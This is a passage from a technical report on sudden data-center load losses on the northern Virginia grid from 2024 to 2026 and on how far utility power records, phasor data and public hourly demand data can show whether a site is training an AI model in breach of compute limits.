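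The patterns in Virginia were also persistent, but Dominion's study did not test whether persistence can identify training. The team has published a year-long record for only one site and has not compared that site with a similar data center that does other work. The record from another training site could look quite different if that site ran one job for months or smoothed its power with batteries.

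Mishra and colleagues find talking with customers useful but too slow to repeat at every site. At the Virginia facility, the 0.4 Hz pattern disappeared on July 22, and the operator's job log could show whether a run ended or its settings changed that day.

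## The load losses in northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026

Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, data centers in northern Virginia took demand off the grid all at once, in amounts at least a hundred times the 10 to 15 MW swing that the AI training site in Virginia caused on a nearby power line. Each time, after a fault on a high-voltage line, the data centers' own equipment switched the servers to backup power. Faults trigger waveform recorders, so the record of these few minutes is unusually detailed.

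### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. An arrestor normally diverts lightning surges to the ground. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025), the line's protection worked correctly and cleared the initial fault in 42 milliseconds.

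Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, so utilities set the circuit breakers to reclose automatically and test the line. The breakers at each end of this line made three attempts, the first at the same time as the other end and the next two at staggered times. The short circuit was still there each time, so the voltage collapsed again and the breakers reopened.

The result was six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. Voltage in the area fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit. The dips totaled only about a third of a second, but the area lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centers.

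Surplus generation raised grid frequency to 60.047 Hz, and the frequency took about four minutes to return to 60 Hz. Voltage rose to 1.07 per unit because the lines were carrying less power. Operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which normally support the voltage.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the event was. Reuters' *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) describes a near miss in which PJM and Dominion had to cut power-plant output to protect the grid. NERC concluded that neither frequency nor voltage reached a worrying level, but warned that larger losses could be harder to handle.

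In the NERC presentation *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) breaks the loss down into about 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations. Individual losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW and averaged about 25 MW. In *A New Threat to Power Grids*, Blunt and Hiller (2026) count about 70 data centers, so some load points may have supplied more than one.

### How backup systems respond

The data centers' response depended on the type of UPS and its settings. Most systems use batteries, either in central units or in the racks. A central unit typically supplies 2 to 5 MW, so a 100 MW site would need 20 to 50 of them. Other sites put a 3 to 4 kW battery unit in each rack. In both designs, the battery takes over when the voltage dips, and the load returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers.

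A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel. During a voltage dip, the flywheel drives a generator while a diesel engine starts and takes over. Staff usually have to transfer the load back to the grid by hand, so even a short dip can keep the load off the grid for a long time.

Some sites with battery systems also count disturbances. Typically, three within one minute cause the site to switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects it. This protects the servers from a supply that keeps failing.

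The table compares three hypothetical sites' demand from the grid in megawatts. It assumes that each site draws 100 MW during the July 2024 dips and that a battery UPS returns its load within three seconds.

| Time | Battery UPS | Rotary UPS | Battery UPS with counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00:20, before the first dip | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7:00:35, after two dips | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 7:00:43, after three dips | 100 | 0 | 0 |
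| 7:02:00, after all six dips | 100 | 0 | 0 |

SCADA readings taken every few seconds could distinguish these three sites. NERC found many variations in the equipment makers' controls and the owners' settings, so a real site may not fit any of the columns.

Data-center engineers often design for the ITIC curve, an industry guideline on the voltage disturbances that computing equipment should tolerate. The curve allows for a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds or a drop to 70% of normal for half a second. All six dips were outside those limits, so a site that followed the curve could be expected to switch to its UPS.

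### Why the third dip removed 1,260 MW

The largest sustained loss came at the third dip, when about 1,260 MW, or 84% of the total, left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reclosing attempts and the data centers' disturbance counters. Readers can check that explanation against NERC's timetable. The last column counts each dip together with any others in the preceding 60 seconds.

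| Dip | Cause | Seconds after first dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Dips within one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrestor failure | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | First reclosing, both ends | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | Second reclosing, end A | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | Second reclosing, end B | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | Third reclosing, end A | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | Third reclosing, end B | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

A counter set to three dips in a minute would trip at the third dip. The fifth dip came 60.4 seconds after the third, so by then the count was back down to two. The rule therefore accounts for one large loss at the third dip and predicts no new losses at the last two.

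NERC's text links the third dip to the third reclosing attempt, while its table labels the same dip the second reclosing at end A. Both would be correct if the text counts the simultaneous first attempts at the two ends separately. The label does not affect the explanation, because the counters respond to voltage dips and the table gives the time of each one.

The timing is consistent with the one-minute setting but does not prove it, because a site that counted three dips within any period of 16 seconds or longer would also have disconnected at the third dip.

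Different reclosing times could have avoided the problem. If each pair of staggered attempts had come more than a minute after the previous dip, the count would never have passed two. NERC advises utilities to consider possible load loss when they set reclosing schemes.

### Instrument records and owners' accounts

NERC does not identify the instruments behind its figures, but their precision narrows the possibilities.

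| Finding | Probable source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time, length and depth of each dip | Fault recorders or protective relays | A 42-millisecond dip is too short for SCADA, or for a phasor unit to time precisely |
| Peak frequency of 60.047 Hz | Phasor units or other frequency sensors | The peak was brief and the figure is precise to 0.001 Hz |
| Rise in voltage to 1.07 per unit | SCADA or phasor units | Operators had time to see it and respond |
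| Loss at each load point, and 1,260 MW at the third dip | SCADA with a fast scan, or a faster instrument | The fourth dip came 5.4 seconds later, so ten-second scans could not reliably separate the two |
| No disconnection by utility equipment | Breaker positions in SCADA, and relay records | These show whether the utility's breakers opened |
| Load stayed off for hours | SCADA or interval meters | Both can follow a change this slow |
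| Transfer to backup power, UPS types and the counting rule | Discussions with data-center owners | This equipment is on the customer's side |

NERC's engineers could see from the grid records that the load had not come back after the voltage recovered, but not why. According to Bauer, they learned on a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, that some sites lock themselves out after several disturbances. They also learned that cooling equipment is critical after a disturbance. The timeline supports the owners' explanation, although NERC did not publish logs from inside the facilities.

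### The loss of February 17, 2025

Seven months later, another high-voltage line failed and about 40 data centers switched to backup power at once, according to Blunt and Hiller. PJM estimates the loss at about 1,500 MW. The figure is 1,800 MW in both NERC's 2026 reliability report, as summarized by Utility Dive, and *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025). The higher figure might include load that returned quickly, but none of these accounts explains the difference.

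Thomas and colleagues blame the facilities' protection settings, which the grid companies did not know and which were not coordinated with one another. None of the accounts gives the times of individual dips, so readers cannot check from them whether the counting rule was responsible again.

Smaller losses are common. A separate event that month removed 428 MW of data-center load, and the American Public Power Association reports that many events in 2025 exceeded 100 MW. CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025) lists three events on the Irish grid, the largest of which reduced data-center demand by 321 MW.

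PJM's senior vice president of operations, Mike Bryson, told Blunt and Hiller that the Virginia losses had caused concern but no emergency. He worried about what would happen if the grid lost 3,000 or 5,000 MW. PJM had a loss on that scale less than five months after their article appeared.

### The loss of July 22, 2026

At 7:56 a.m., one of the two conductors in one phase of a 230 kV line pulled out of its metal sleeve. Dominion's preliminary findings, published in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), suggest that the sleeve had overheated because workers had not tightened nearby bolts correctly. The company inspected the line's other bolts, found no problems, and planned to complete a formal analysis of the cause in September 2026.

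The protection cleared the fault in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, and the breakers again tried to reclose. The attempts came at almost the same intervals as in 2024:

| Event | Seconds after first fault, 2024 | Seconds after first fault, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reclosing, both ends | 0.5 | Less than 1 |
| Second reclosing | 15.9 and 21.3 | 16 and 21 |
| Third reclosing | 76.2 and 81.7 | 76 and 81 |
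| Main load loss | 15.9 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |
| Second load loss | None reported | 91 (1,099 MW) |

The 2026 timeline is consistent with the counting rule, but Dominion and PJM do not say that counters caused the loss. A one-minute counter would have tripped 16 seconds after the first fault, eight seconds before the loss appears in Dominion's log. Telemetry delays could explain that gap. Wharton says only that the transfer was probably due to the data centers' voltage ride-through performance.

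PJM and Dominion attribute the second wave to high voltage. The first wave left the lines lightly loaded, the voltage rose, and more data centers switched to backup power. However, the second wave came more than a minute after the first and only ten seconds after the final reclosing attempt, so the last two dips may also have contributed.

Dominion brought the voltage down by switching off capacitor banks and connecting two reactors, which absorb reactive power. Some of the capacitor banks disconnected automatically. Nearby generators also helped, one of them by absorbing 266 MVAr.

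The size of the loss depends on the measurement:

| Measurement | Before (MW) | After (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's total load | 99,984 | 96,205 | 3,779 |
| Load in the Dominion zone | 17,448 | 13,579 | 3,869 |
| Sum of the two waves | – | – | 4,069 |

PJM and Dominion both use a rounded figure of 3,800 MW. The sum of the waves could be higher because some sites returned to the grid between them. The timestamps also conflict. PJM's total had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's log. The companies' clocks may have differed, or Dominion may have logged some of the losses late.

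PJM's area control error rose from −246 to +3,928 MW in one minute. Area control error is the difference between a region's actual and scheduled flows to its neighbors, adjusted for frequency. PJM's net exports increased by 3,185 MW in 30 seconds as the surplus spread to other regions, so operators outside PJM could have seen much of the event on their own lines. PJM's operators cut generation and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

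Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the data centers disconnect too early. According to a commentary in Power Magazine, each site's settings are reasonable on their own, because switching to a battery costs almost nothing and losing power to the servers can be very expensive. But companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so many sites now react to the same voltage dip in the same way. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to write standards for these loads, with ride-through rules expected in 2027.

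### Estimating the loss from frequency

All the generators on the Eastern Interconnection run at nearly the same frequency, so someone far from Virginia can measure a loss of this size with a good sensor. The simplest estimate is

$$\Delta P \approx \beta\,(f_{\text{peak}}-f_0)$$

where $\Delta P$ is the lost load, $f_0$ is the frequency just before the loss, and $f_{\text{peak}}$ is the highest frequency after it. The response $\beta$ is the number of megawatts that would move the frequency by 1 Hz. It changes with the generators in service, their spinning mass and how strongly their controls respond.

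Without a published value of $\beta$ for that moment, an analyst can estimate it from an earlier event. In 2024, a loss of 1,500 MW pushed the frequency to 60.047 Hz. If the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz, $\beta$ was about 31,900 MW per hertz. At that value of $\beta$, the 2026 peak of 60.092 Hz implies a loss of about 2,940 MW, 23% below the official 3,800 MW.

That estimate is very close to the 2,970 MW in the first wave, and in Dominion's log the second wave comes after the frequency peak. That timing would explain the shortfall, but it conflicts with PJM's load readings, which show nearly the whole loss by 7:56:45. The close match could be a coincidence.

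The estimate for 2026 depends heavily on the starting frequency. If that was 0.01 Hz above or below 60 Hz in each event, the estimate could be anywhere from about 2,200 to 4,100 MW. A better calibration would use several events with known losses that occurred in similar seasons and at similar times of day.

An analyst with faster data can instead measure how quickly the frequency starts to rise, before the generators' controls respond:

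$$\Delta P = \frac{2E_k}{f_0}\,\frac{df}{dt}$$

Here $E_k$ is the energy stored in all the spinning machines on the interconnection. If they store 1.5 million megawatt-seconds, a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of load raises the frequency by 0.06 Hz per second. At that rate the frequency would reach the 2026 peak in about 1.5 seconds, so a SCADA system that scans every four seconds would miss the initial slope. This method requires a good estimate of $E_k$ but not $\beta$. It also underestimates the loss if the sites disconnect over several seconds.

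Neither method can identify a single data center. The largest individual loss in that event, 85 MW, would move the frequency by less than 0.003 Hz under the 2024 calibration, which is easy to miss among the grid's ordinary variations. Frequency measurements also cannot distinguish between types of load, because a pumped-storage plant that suddenly stopped pumping would have the same effect as a data center of equal size.

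### What an outside sensor network recorded

Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million power-quality sensors on customers' premises, recorded the 2026 event without using the grid companies' instruments. Its sensors detected the start at 7:56:09 a.m., the same second as the first fault in Dominion's log, and recorded a rise in frequency across the whole Eastern Interconnection.

The voltage measurements showed where the disturbance occurred. The sensors measured deep dips across northern Virginia and Maryland, consistent with the fault and the reclosing attempts. Voltage then rose, most strongly in the same area, as the data centers disconnected. Smaller rises reached the far western part of the interconnection. The strongest effects lasted about two minutes, and the frequency took about ten minutes to recover.

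McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported on the day of the disturbance that Ting's chief executive had placed its center in northern Virginia. No one had yet announced the cause, but PJM's public operations data already showed that more than 3 GW of demand had gone offline. Dominion did not respond to McLaughlin's request for comment.

Ting Labs also puts the loss at about 3 GW, close to the frequency estimate of 2,940 MW. But its account shows no calculation and draws partly on public reports, so the figure may have come from PJM. Ting has a commercial interest in showing what its sensors can add to utilities' data. The second-by-second agreement between Ting's data and Dominion's log is stronger evidence of what the network can do than the 3 GW figure.

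An outside group could therefore determine when a large loss began, roughly where it was centered and how long the grid took to recover. But it would need measurements from the area's data centers' own connections to identify which ones had disconnected from the grid.

### What the losses reveal about the sites

In July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-center load suddenly dropped off the grid, equal to 22% of all demand in the Dominion zone. That figure is a minimum for the data-center load connected at that moment. The total was probably higher because some sites may have stayed on the grid. Dominion gives maximum loads of about 4,250 MW for the data-center cluster in Loudoun County and 2,190 MW for the one in Prince William County. The loss equaled about 59% of those two figures combined, although the clusters may not reach their maximums at the same time.

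If a site's load falls from 85 to 10 MW, about 75 MW of its equipment has moved to backup power. The 10 MW still on the grid might be supplying offices, or cooling equipment that the backup system does not cover.

A utility could infer some of a site's protection settings from records of several faults. A site that always disconnects on the first voltage dip may have a rotary UPS, while one that disconnects only on the third probably has a counter. The depth of the dips also matters, because a shallow dip may not count as a disturbance. One event is seldom enough to determine the exact voltage threshold or time limit.

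The time a site takes to return to the grid can help show how much backup generation it has. Batteries run down within minutes, so sites that keep their servers running for hours need generators. If all the sites that disconnected at the third dip in 2024 kept running, they had at least 1,260 MW of generating capacity together. A utility can therefore use a fault to estimate a site's minimum generating capacity, including any undeclared generators, without an inspection.

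In 2026, customers returned their load within 30 minutes, whereas most of the load lost in 2024 took hours to return. Returning 3,800 MW in half an hour adds an average of 127 MW a minute, which operators must match with generation. NERC recommends that utilities agree in advance with large customers on how fast load will reconnect.

These measurements do not show what the computers were doing. If its backup systems worked, a site could train a model or answer users' requests throughout the event while drawing no power from the grid. The loss of load also does not prove that a site is a data center. ERCOT's list of similar events in Texas, presented at a NERC conference (2026), includes three in which the lost load was a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors.

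## What a power record can and cannot prove about a workload

Suppose an inspector wants to show from a utility's records that a data center trained an AI model above a legal limit on computation. No utility instrument measures this directly, so the inspector has to establish that the site drew a certain amount of power, that the power went to computing, that the computing was AI training, that the training was a single run, and that the run exceeded the limit. If the inspector is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

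### From megawatts to a training run

| Claim | Record that supports it | What else could produce that record | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site draws 100 MW | Billing meter and SCADA | A false signal that reaches both instruments | A second meter with its own transformers |
| The power goes to computing | A high, flat load day and night | A smelter, chip factory or paper mill | The connection request, satellite images, a visit |
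| The computing is AI training | Swings every one to ten seconds in phasor data | Periodic inference, other repetitive computing, faulty controls | Job logs, sensors near the chips |
| The training is one run | One rhythm that lasts for weeks | Several runs with the same settings | Job logs and saved checkpoints |
| The run exceeds the limit | Energy used while it lasted | Inefficient chips, other tenants' work | Chip types and numbers, the run's settings |

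For a known data center, the utility usually has a form stating what the site is for. An undeclared one is harder to find, because other sites can have similar loads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a steady 10 MW load also fits chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines use their power for computing, but not for AI. The paper cites a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW.

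The legality of the training can depend on whether it was one run. The $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations in the earlier H100 estimate could be one run well above California's threshold of $10^{26}$, or two runs of $0.9 \times 10^{26}$, both below it. The billing meter would record the same energy in either case. Phasor data might show a change in the load's rhythm between two runs, but new settings within one run could cause the same change.

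### Two explanations for the same drop

A sudden fall in load might mean that a run has ended or that the site has moved some equipment to batteries. Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Center Load Reductions* that these two events can look identical at the point of interconnection.

Suppose a site's load falls from 100 to 80 MW. Either a fifth of the equipment has left the grid while the computers carry on, or all of it is still connected and the workload is a fifth smaller. The site's current is

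$$i=\eta\,G(v,u)$$

where $\eta$ is the share of the equipment that is connected, $v$ is the voltage, $u$ is the computers' demand for power, and $G$ is the current the site would draw with everything connected. Once the load has settled, and if demand does not depend on voltage, the current at a given voltage is proportional to demand. Therefore

$$0.8\,G(v,u)=1\times G(v,\,0.8u)$$

The left side is the site with a fifth of its equipment disconnected, and the right side is the site with the smaller workload. The grid responds only to the site's current, so equal currents also produce equal voltages, and a more accurate meter would not help distinguish the two cases.

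The two cases can differ while the load is changing. Protection can cut off current within a few hundredths of a second, whereas a change in workload reaches the grid more slowly, through the power supplies' stored energy and controls. Albustami and colleagues measure the separation as a distance $d$, which is at least

$$d\ge\frac{\lVert\Delta i_{\text{fast}}\rVert}{\sigma}$$

where $\Delta i_{\text{fast}}$ is the part of the disconnection that is too fast for any workload change to imitate but slow enough for the recorder to capture, and $\sigma$ is the noise in the current measurement. If the two explanations are equally likely, the best test is wrong with probability $Q(d/2)$, where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. An error rate of 5% therefore requires a $d$ of about 3.3. A larger drop, faster protection, slower workload response and a faster recorder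 all increase $d$.

This test requires an accurate model of the facility. In one simulation, three of a site's ten groups of equipment disconnected, and the best-matching change in workload reproduced the site's current with an error of less than 3% of the current removed. The models that Albustami and colleagues fitted to their test sites had errors of up to 22%. Models with errors that large are far too inaccurate to detect such a small difference.

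Reactive power can help distinguish a full-site disconnection from a drop in workload. In the two data-center models, when every converter stopped drawing power, their input filters stayed energized and more than 99% of the remaining current was reactive. After a drop in workload, 28% to 45% of the current was reactive. The reactive share was 40% in one partial disconnection and 14% in another, so it does not reliably identify partial disconnections.

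Data on the computers' own power demand make the distinction much easier. Albustami and colleagues tested the method on simulations of two data centers and a cryptocurrency mine. Without workload data, it wrongly reported a disconnection in 47% to 86% of the events that had none, depending on the site and the time window. With workload data, it made no such errors during the disturbance and one afterwards, in one of seven events at the mine. For the data centers, it then estimated the disconnected load with an error of at most 7% of the site's earlier power. Fast recording still mattered, because when the team reduced the data to 60 readings a second, the method wrongly reported a disconnection during the disturbance in 16 of 31 events that had none.

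The workload data must not fall when equipment disconnects from the grid, so power measured at the UPS output is suitable but power measured at the site's input is not. The UPS sensor is on the customer's side, so an inspector who relies on it loses the independence of the utility's meter. Workload data are also not enough by themselves. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that these data describe what the computers were asked to do, not how the power equipment turned that into current on the grid.

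### Hard cases

Several tenants may share one meter, so a 12 MW swing at 0.4 Hz could come from a 24 MW job that swings by half its power or from a 60 MW job that swings by a fifth. The utility can see that a load is cycling but cannot tell how much of the site's energy that load uses. The landlord's meters for each tenant could show this.

A developer can also spread one run over several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for this by measuring how much of the variation at several substations follows a single shared pattern. If every pair of $N$ substations has the same correlation $\rho$, their index is

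$$\text{SI}=\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

For three sites, the index is 0.33 if their loads vary independently and 0.87 if the correlation is 0.8. The calculation also shows which substations contribute most to the shared pattern.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with three AI sites, not on utility data. They assume that communication between the sites makes power spike for 10 to 30 seconds, but the engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia recorded dips that usually repeated every few seconds. Shared weather and electricity prices can also make loads rise and fall together. The index is therefore evidence of coordination but not necessarily of training. A training run whose sites exchanged results less often would probably leave a weaker shared pattern.

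Many small jobs at one site are hard to tell apart in a power record. If 25 equal, independent jobs replace the single job behind a 12 MW swing, the site's total power typically varies by only a fifth as much. If their spectral peaks were spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 Hz, they would be about 0.04 Hz apart, and small variations in iteration time would merge some of them. The site's record could then look much like that of an ordinary cloud data center.

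Neither a flat load nor a regular swing proves whether a site is running training or inference. An inference site at steady high load and a training site with good batteries can both draw an almost flat 100 MW. Inference load can also swing regularly, for example when a company runs a large batch of test questions through a model.

If batteries have smoothed the load, an inspector could put a meter between the batteries and the accelerators. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests metering the batteries themselves, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training they conceal. Both options require access to the site, and if the batteries are inside the racks, the meters would have to be close to the chips.

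A site that generates all its own power may not appear in the utility's records at all, though fuel deliveries or satellite images could still reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, unless deliberately hidden, data centers above about 10 MW can be reliably found by satellite because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building.

### What training detectors have been tested on

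*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a detector for a site that has declared only inference. It divides a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. It then looks for a rhythm that stays strong while its frequency drifts:

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\ldots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_{k_j,j}-\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

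Here $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency step chosen in frame $j$, and $L$ is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the frame's median. Each step is 0.0625 Hz wide. The second sum penalizes jumps in frequency between frames, so random peaks at different frequencies score poorly. The detector raises an alarm if $V$ exceeds a level that only 1% of simulated inference records reach.

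In simulations, the detection method caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them. It needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary SCADA is therefore too slow, but a phasor measurement unit is fast enough.

Of eight ways to disguise a run's schedule, only large variations in the work per iteration often hid training from the detector. The most effective version hid it in 73% of five-minute records, but a full day of monitoring detected 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

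The simulations may be easier than a real site. The researchers built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measurements. Their frequency range also starts above 0.2 Hz, the most common rhythm at the Virginia site, although multiples of 0.2 Hz would fall within it.

A bigger problem is that the method detects a regular cycle, not training. In tests on five simulated loads that did not train a model, each of three broader classifiers labeled every load as training in at least 97% of records. Two loads were close to real training because one calculated updates and discarded them, and the other calculated gradients without applying them. The other three were a repetitive non-AI calculation, an oscillating power controller, and inference requests that arrived in regular waves.

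Sensors near the chips provide more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator. They sampled the current 10 million times a second while the accelerator ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings.

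That accuracy does not carry over to a utility's instruments. The probe does not measure changes slower than 34 Hz, so it misses the iteration rhythm that a phasor unit would record. It relies on faster changes, which may not be visible in a site's total load. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements at the accelerator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the accelerator's built-in sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method averaged 98.2% accuracy but fell to 42.6% in the hardest disguised case. The operator's own software reads the sensors, so a dishonest operator could falsify the data.

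No one appears to have published error rates for a classifier that detects training jobs from a utility's own records. Mishra and colleagues come closest with their phasor data from the Virginia site, but their changepoint software does not identify the workload. The three logged training jobs in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* are too few to estimate error rates. A convincing test would need utility records and job logs from many sites, including inference centers and cryptocurrency mines, and would score the classifier on sites not used to build it.

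### When few sites run large training jobs

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false accusations if most sites are innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 of them and ten are running large training jobs that they have not declared. With 96% detection and 1% false alarms, one five-minute check flags 9.6 of the ten on average, along with 9.9 of the other 990. The chance that a flagged site is training is

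$$P=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.01\times0.96}{0.01\times0.96+0.99\times0.01}\approx0.49$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sites that are training, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate.

Repeating this check every five minutes would produce about 2,850 false alarms a day. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore also describes a test that combines a whole day's results, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In simulation, this test produced three false alarms in 2,000 records. The table uses the 0.1% target rate and the 87% detection rate for the best-disguised runs.

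| Share of sites that are training | Chance a flagged site is training, one check | Chance a flagged site is training, day-long test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 47% |

These figures assume that the 990 sites not running training resemble the simulated inference load. Suppose 20 of them have a regular cycle for some other reason and the day-long test flags them all. The regulator would then have about 30 flagged sites, fewer than nine of them training, and the chance that a flagged site was training would fall from 90% to 29%. Monitoring for longer would not help, because the test would keep flagging those 20 sites.

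Such a detector would be more useful for choosing which sites to inspect than for proving a violation. Without the 20 look-alikes, the day-long test would leave about 990 sites unflagged, and only one or two of them would be training. That estimate does not cover training runs with smoothed power or a rhythm outside the detector's range.

### Proposals to verify AI rules with energy data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring as one of ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs. A government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, then estimate a site's computation from its energy use. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who have used electricity consumption to question China's reported growth.

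Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that estimating operations from energy use needs more research. They also expect evasion, such as placing a data center inside a power plant.

Later work found the conversion to be weak against a dishonest operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assume that the operator declares some work and that inspectors can confirm it ran. They then calculate how much additional, hidden work the energy record could fail to exclude:

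$$\beta=\min\left[sh+b,\;(1-h)\gamma\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the hidden work as a fraction of the most the chip could do in the declared number format, and $h$ is the share of that capacity the declared work uses. The first term is a limit set by energy, where $s$ reflects uncertainty about the energy per operation and $b$ reflects uncertainty about idle power. The second term is a limit set by the chip's spare time, where $\gamma$ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs.

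Their measurements on Nvidia A100 accelerators give values of about 2.1 for $s$ and 0.26 for $b$. If the declared work uses 16-bit arithmetic and the hidden work uses 8-bit arithmetic, $\gamma$ is 2. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of capacity and $\beta$ is 1.16. The energy record could therefore be consistent with more hidden work than the chip could do at 16 bits in the whole period.

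That figure is a cautious upper bound, because a single real schedule may not be able to combine all the worst conditions. Kimpson and colleagues still constructed a schedule that hid 0.41 of capacity while matching an honest run's energy use. Energy data are much more useful when inspectors can also check what the operator has declared. If they can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the bound falls to 0.059.

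Two proposals recognize the problem of training runs divided among sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power draw may help distinguish AI development from deployment, but warns that developers are getting better at training across many small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers exempting sites with too few chips for a large run. Those exemptions could become unsafe if better distributed training lets several small sites carry out a large run together.

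Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found power monitoring in five. They conclude that it loses much of its value as facilities get smaller. A 10 MW load is visible to the utility but not distinctive. At 1 MW, a data center resembles a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse, and at 100 kW it is one of millions of similar commercial customers in the United States. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government could refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power monitoring with satellite and aerial images, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

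A power record is most conclusive when a site is supposed to be switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that chips drawing no power cannot contribute to a forbidden run, although shutting them down could be very costly. Inspectors would not have to identify a workload there, but they would still need to check for generators and batteries behind the meter.

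## Searching public hourly demand data for training runs

An outside researcher, or a foreign inspector whom the utility refuses to help, can get regional demand totals but not the meter and telemetry records of a single site. US grid operators publish the totals every hour and sometimes every five minutes. A large training run adds to its region's total, but so do hot afternoons, new houses and other data centers.

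### What anyone can download

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects hourly electricity demand data on Form EIA-930. By its count, 63 balancing authorities in the contiguous United States submit the form. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand matched in its area, which may be one utility's territory or, in PJM's case, all or part of 13 states. Since July 2018, some of the larger authorities have also reported demand by subregion. PJM's subregions include the Dominion zone in Virginia.

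Balancing authorities calculate demand instead of metering it. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930* explains that they subtract the net flow to their neighbors from their total metered generation, so an error in either figure becomes an error in demand. Neighboring authorities sometimes report different figures for the flow between them. In the cooperative's example, one authority reports receiving 100 MWh while the other reports sending 50 MWh.

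EIA (2022) asks for each hour's demand within 60 minutes and for subregion figures within a month. Authorities should correct estimates within three days, or as soon as they have final data, and resubmit within 30 days if they discover an unexpected error above 10 MWh in any hour. EIA publishes each authority's figures largely as they arrive. Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020), in *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*, found that 2.2% of the hourly values were missing and another 0.5% were implausible or suspicious.

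PJM and ERCOT publish their own demand data. ERCOT's *Load* page gives hourly demand by weather zone, forecast zone and study area. PJM's *Hourly Load Data* describes its hourly figures as preliminary until the billing cycle ends. The fastest feed, PJM's *Instantaneous Load*, comes from raw telemetry, and PJM warns that it is approximate and unofficial. Grid Status' *Source code for gridstatus.pjm*, part of a free software tool, retrieves this feed at five-minute intervals for the last 30 days. PJM forbids non-members to redistribute its data or anything derived from them, according to its *Data Miner* page, which could be a problem for an oversight group that wants to publish its evidence.

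| Data | Smallest area | Interval | Delay | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-930 | Balancing authority, or subregion for some | 1 hour | About an hour; up to a month for subregions | Corrections over days or weeks |
| PJM hourly load | Zone, such as Dominion | 1 hour | About a day | Preliminary until the billing cycle ends |
| PJM instantaneous load | Zone | 5 minutes | Minutes | PJM typically does not fill gaps |
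| ERCOT load | Weather zone, forecast zone or study area | 1 hour | Same day or next day | Not stated on the load page |

### What an hourly average keeps

Power demand during training rises and falls every few seconds, and these swings average out in hourly data. PJM's five-minute readings don't average them out, but a 12 MW swing is too small to see in a zone that draws more than 17,000 MW.

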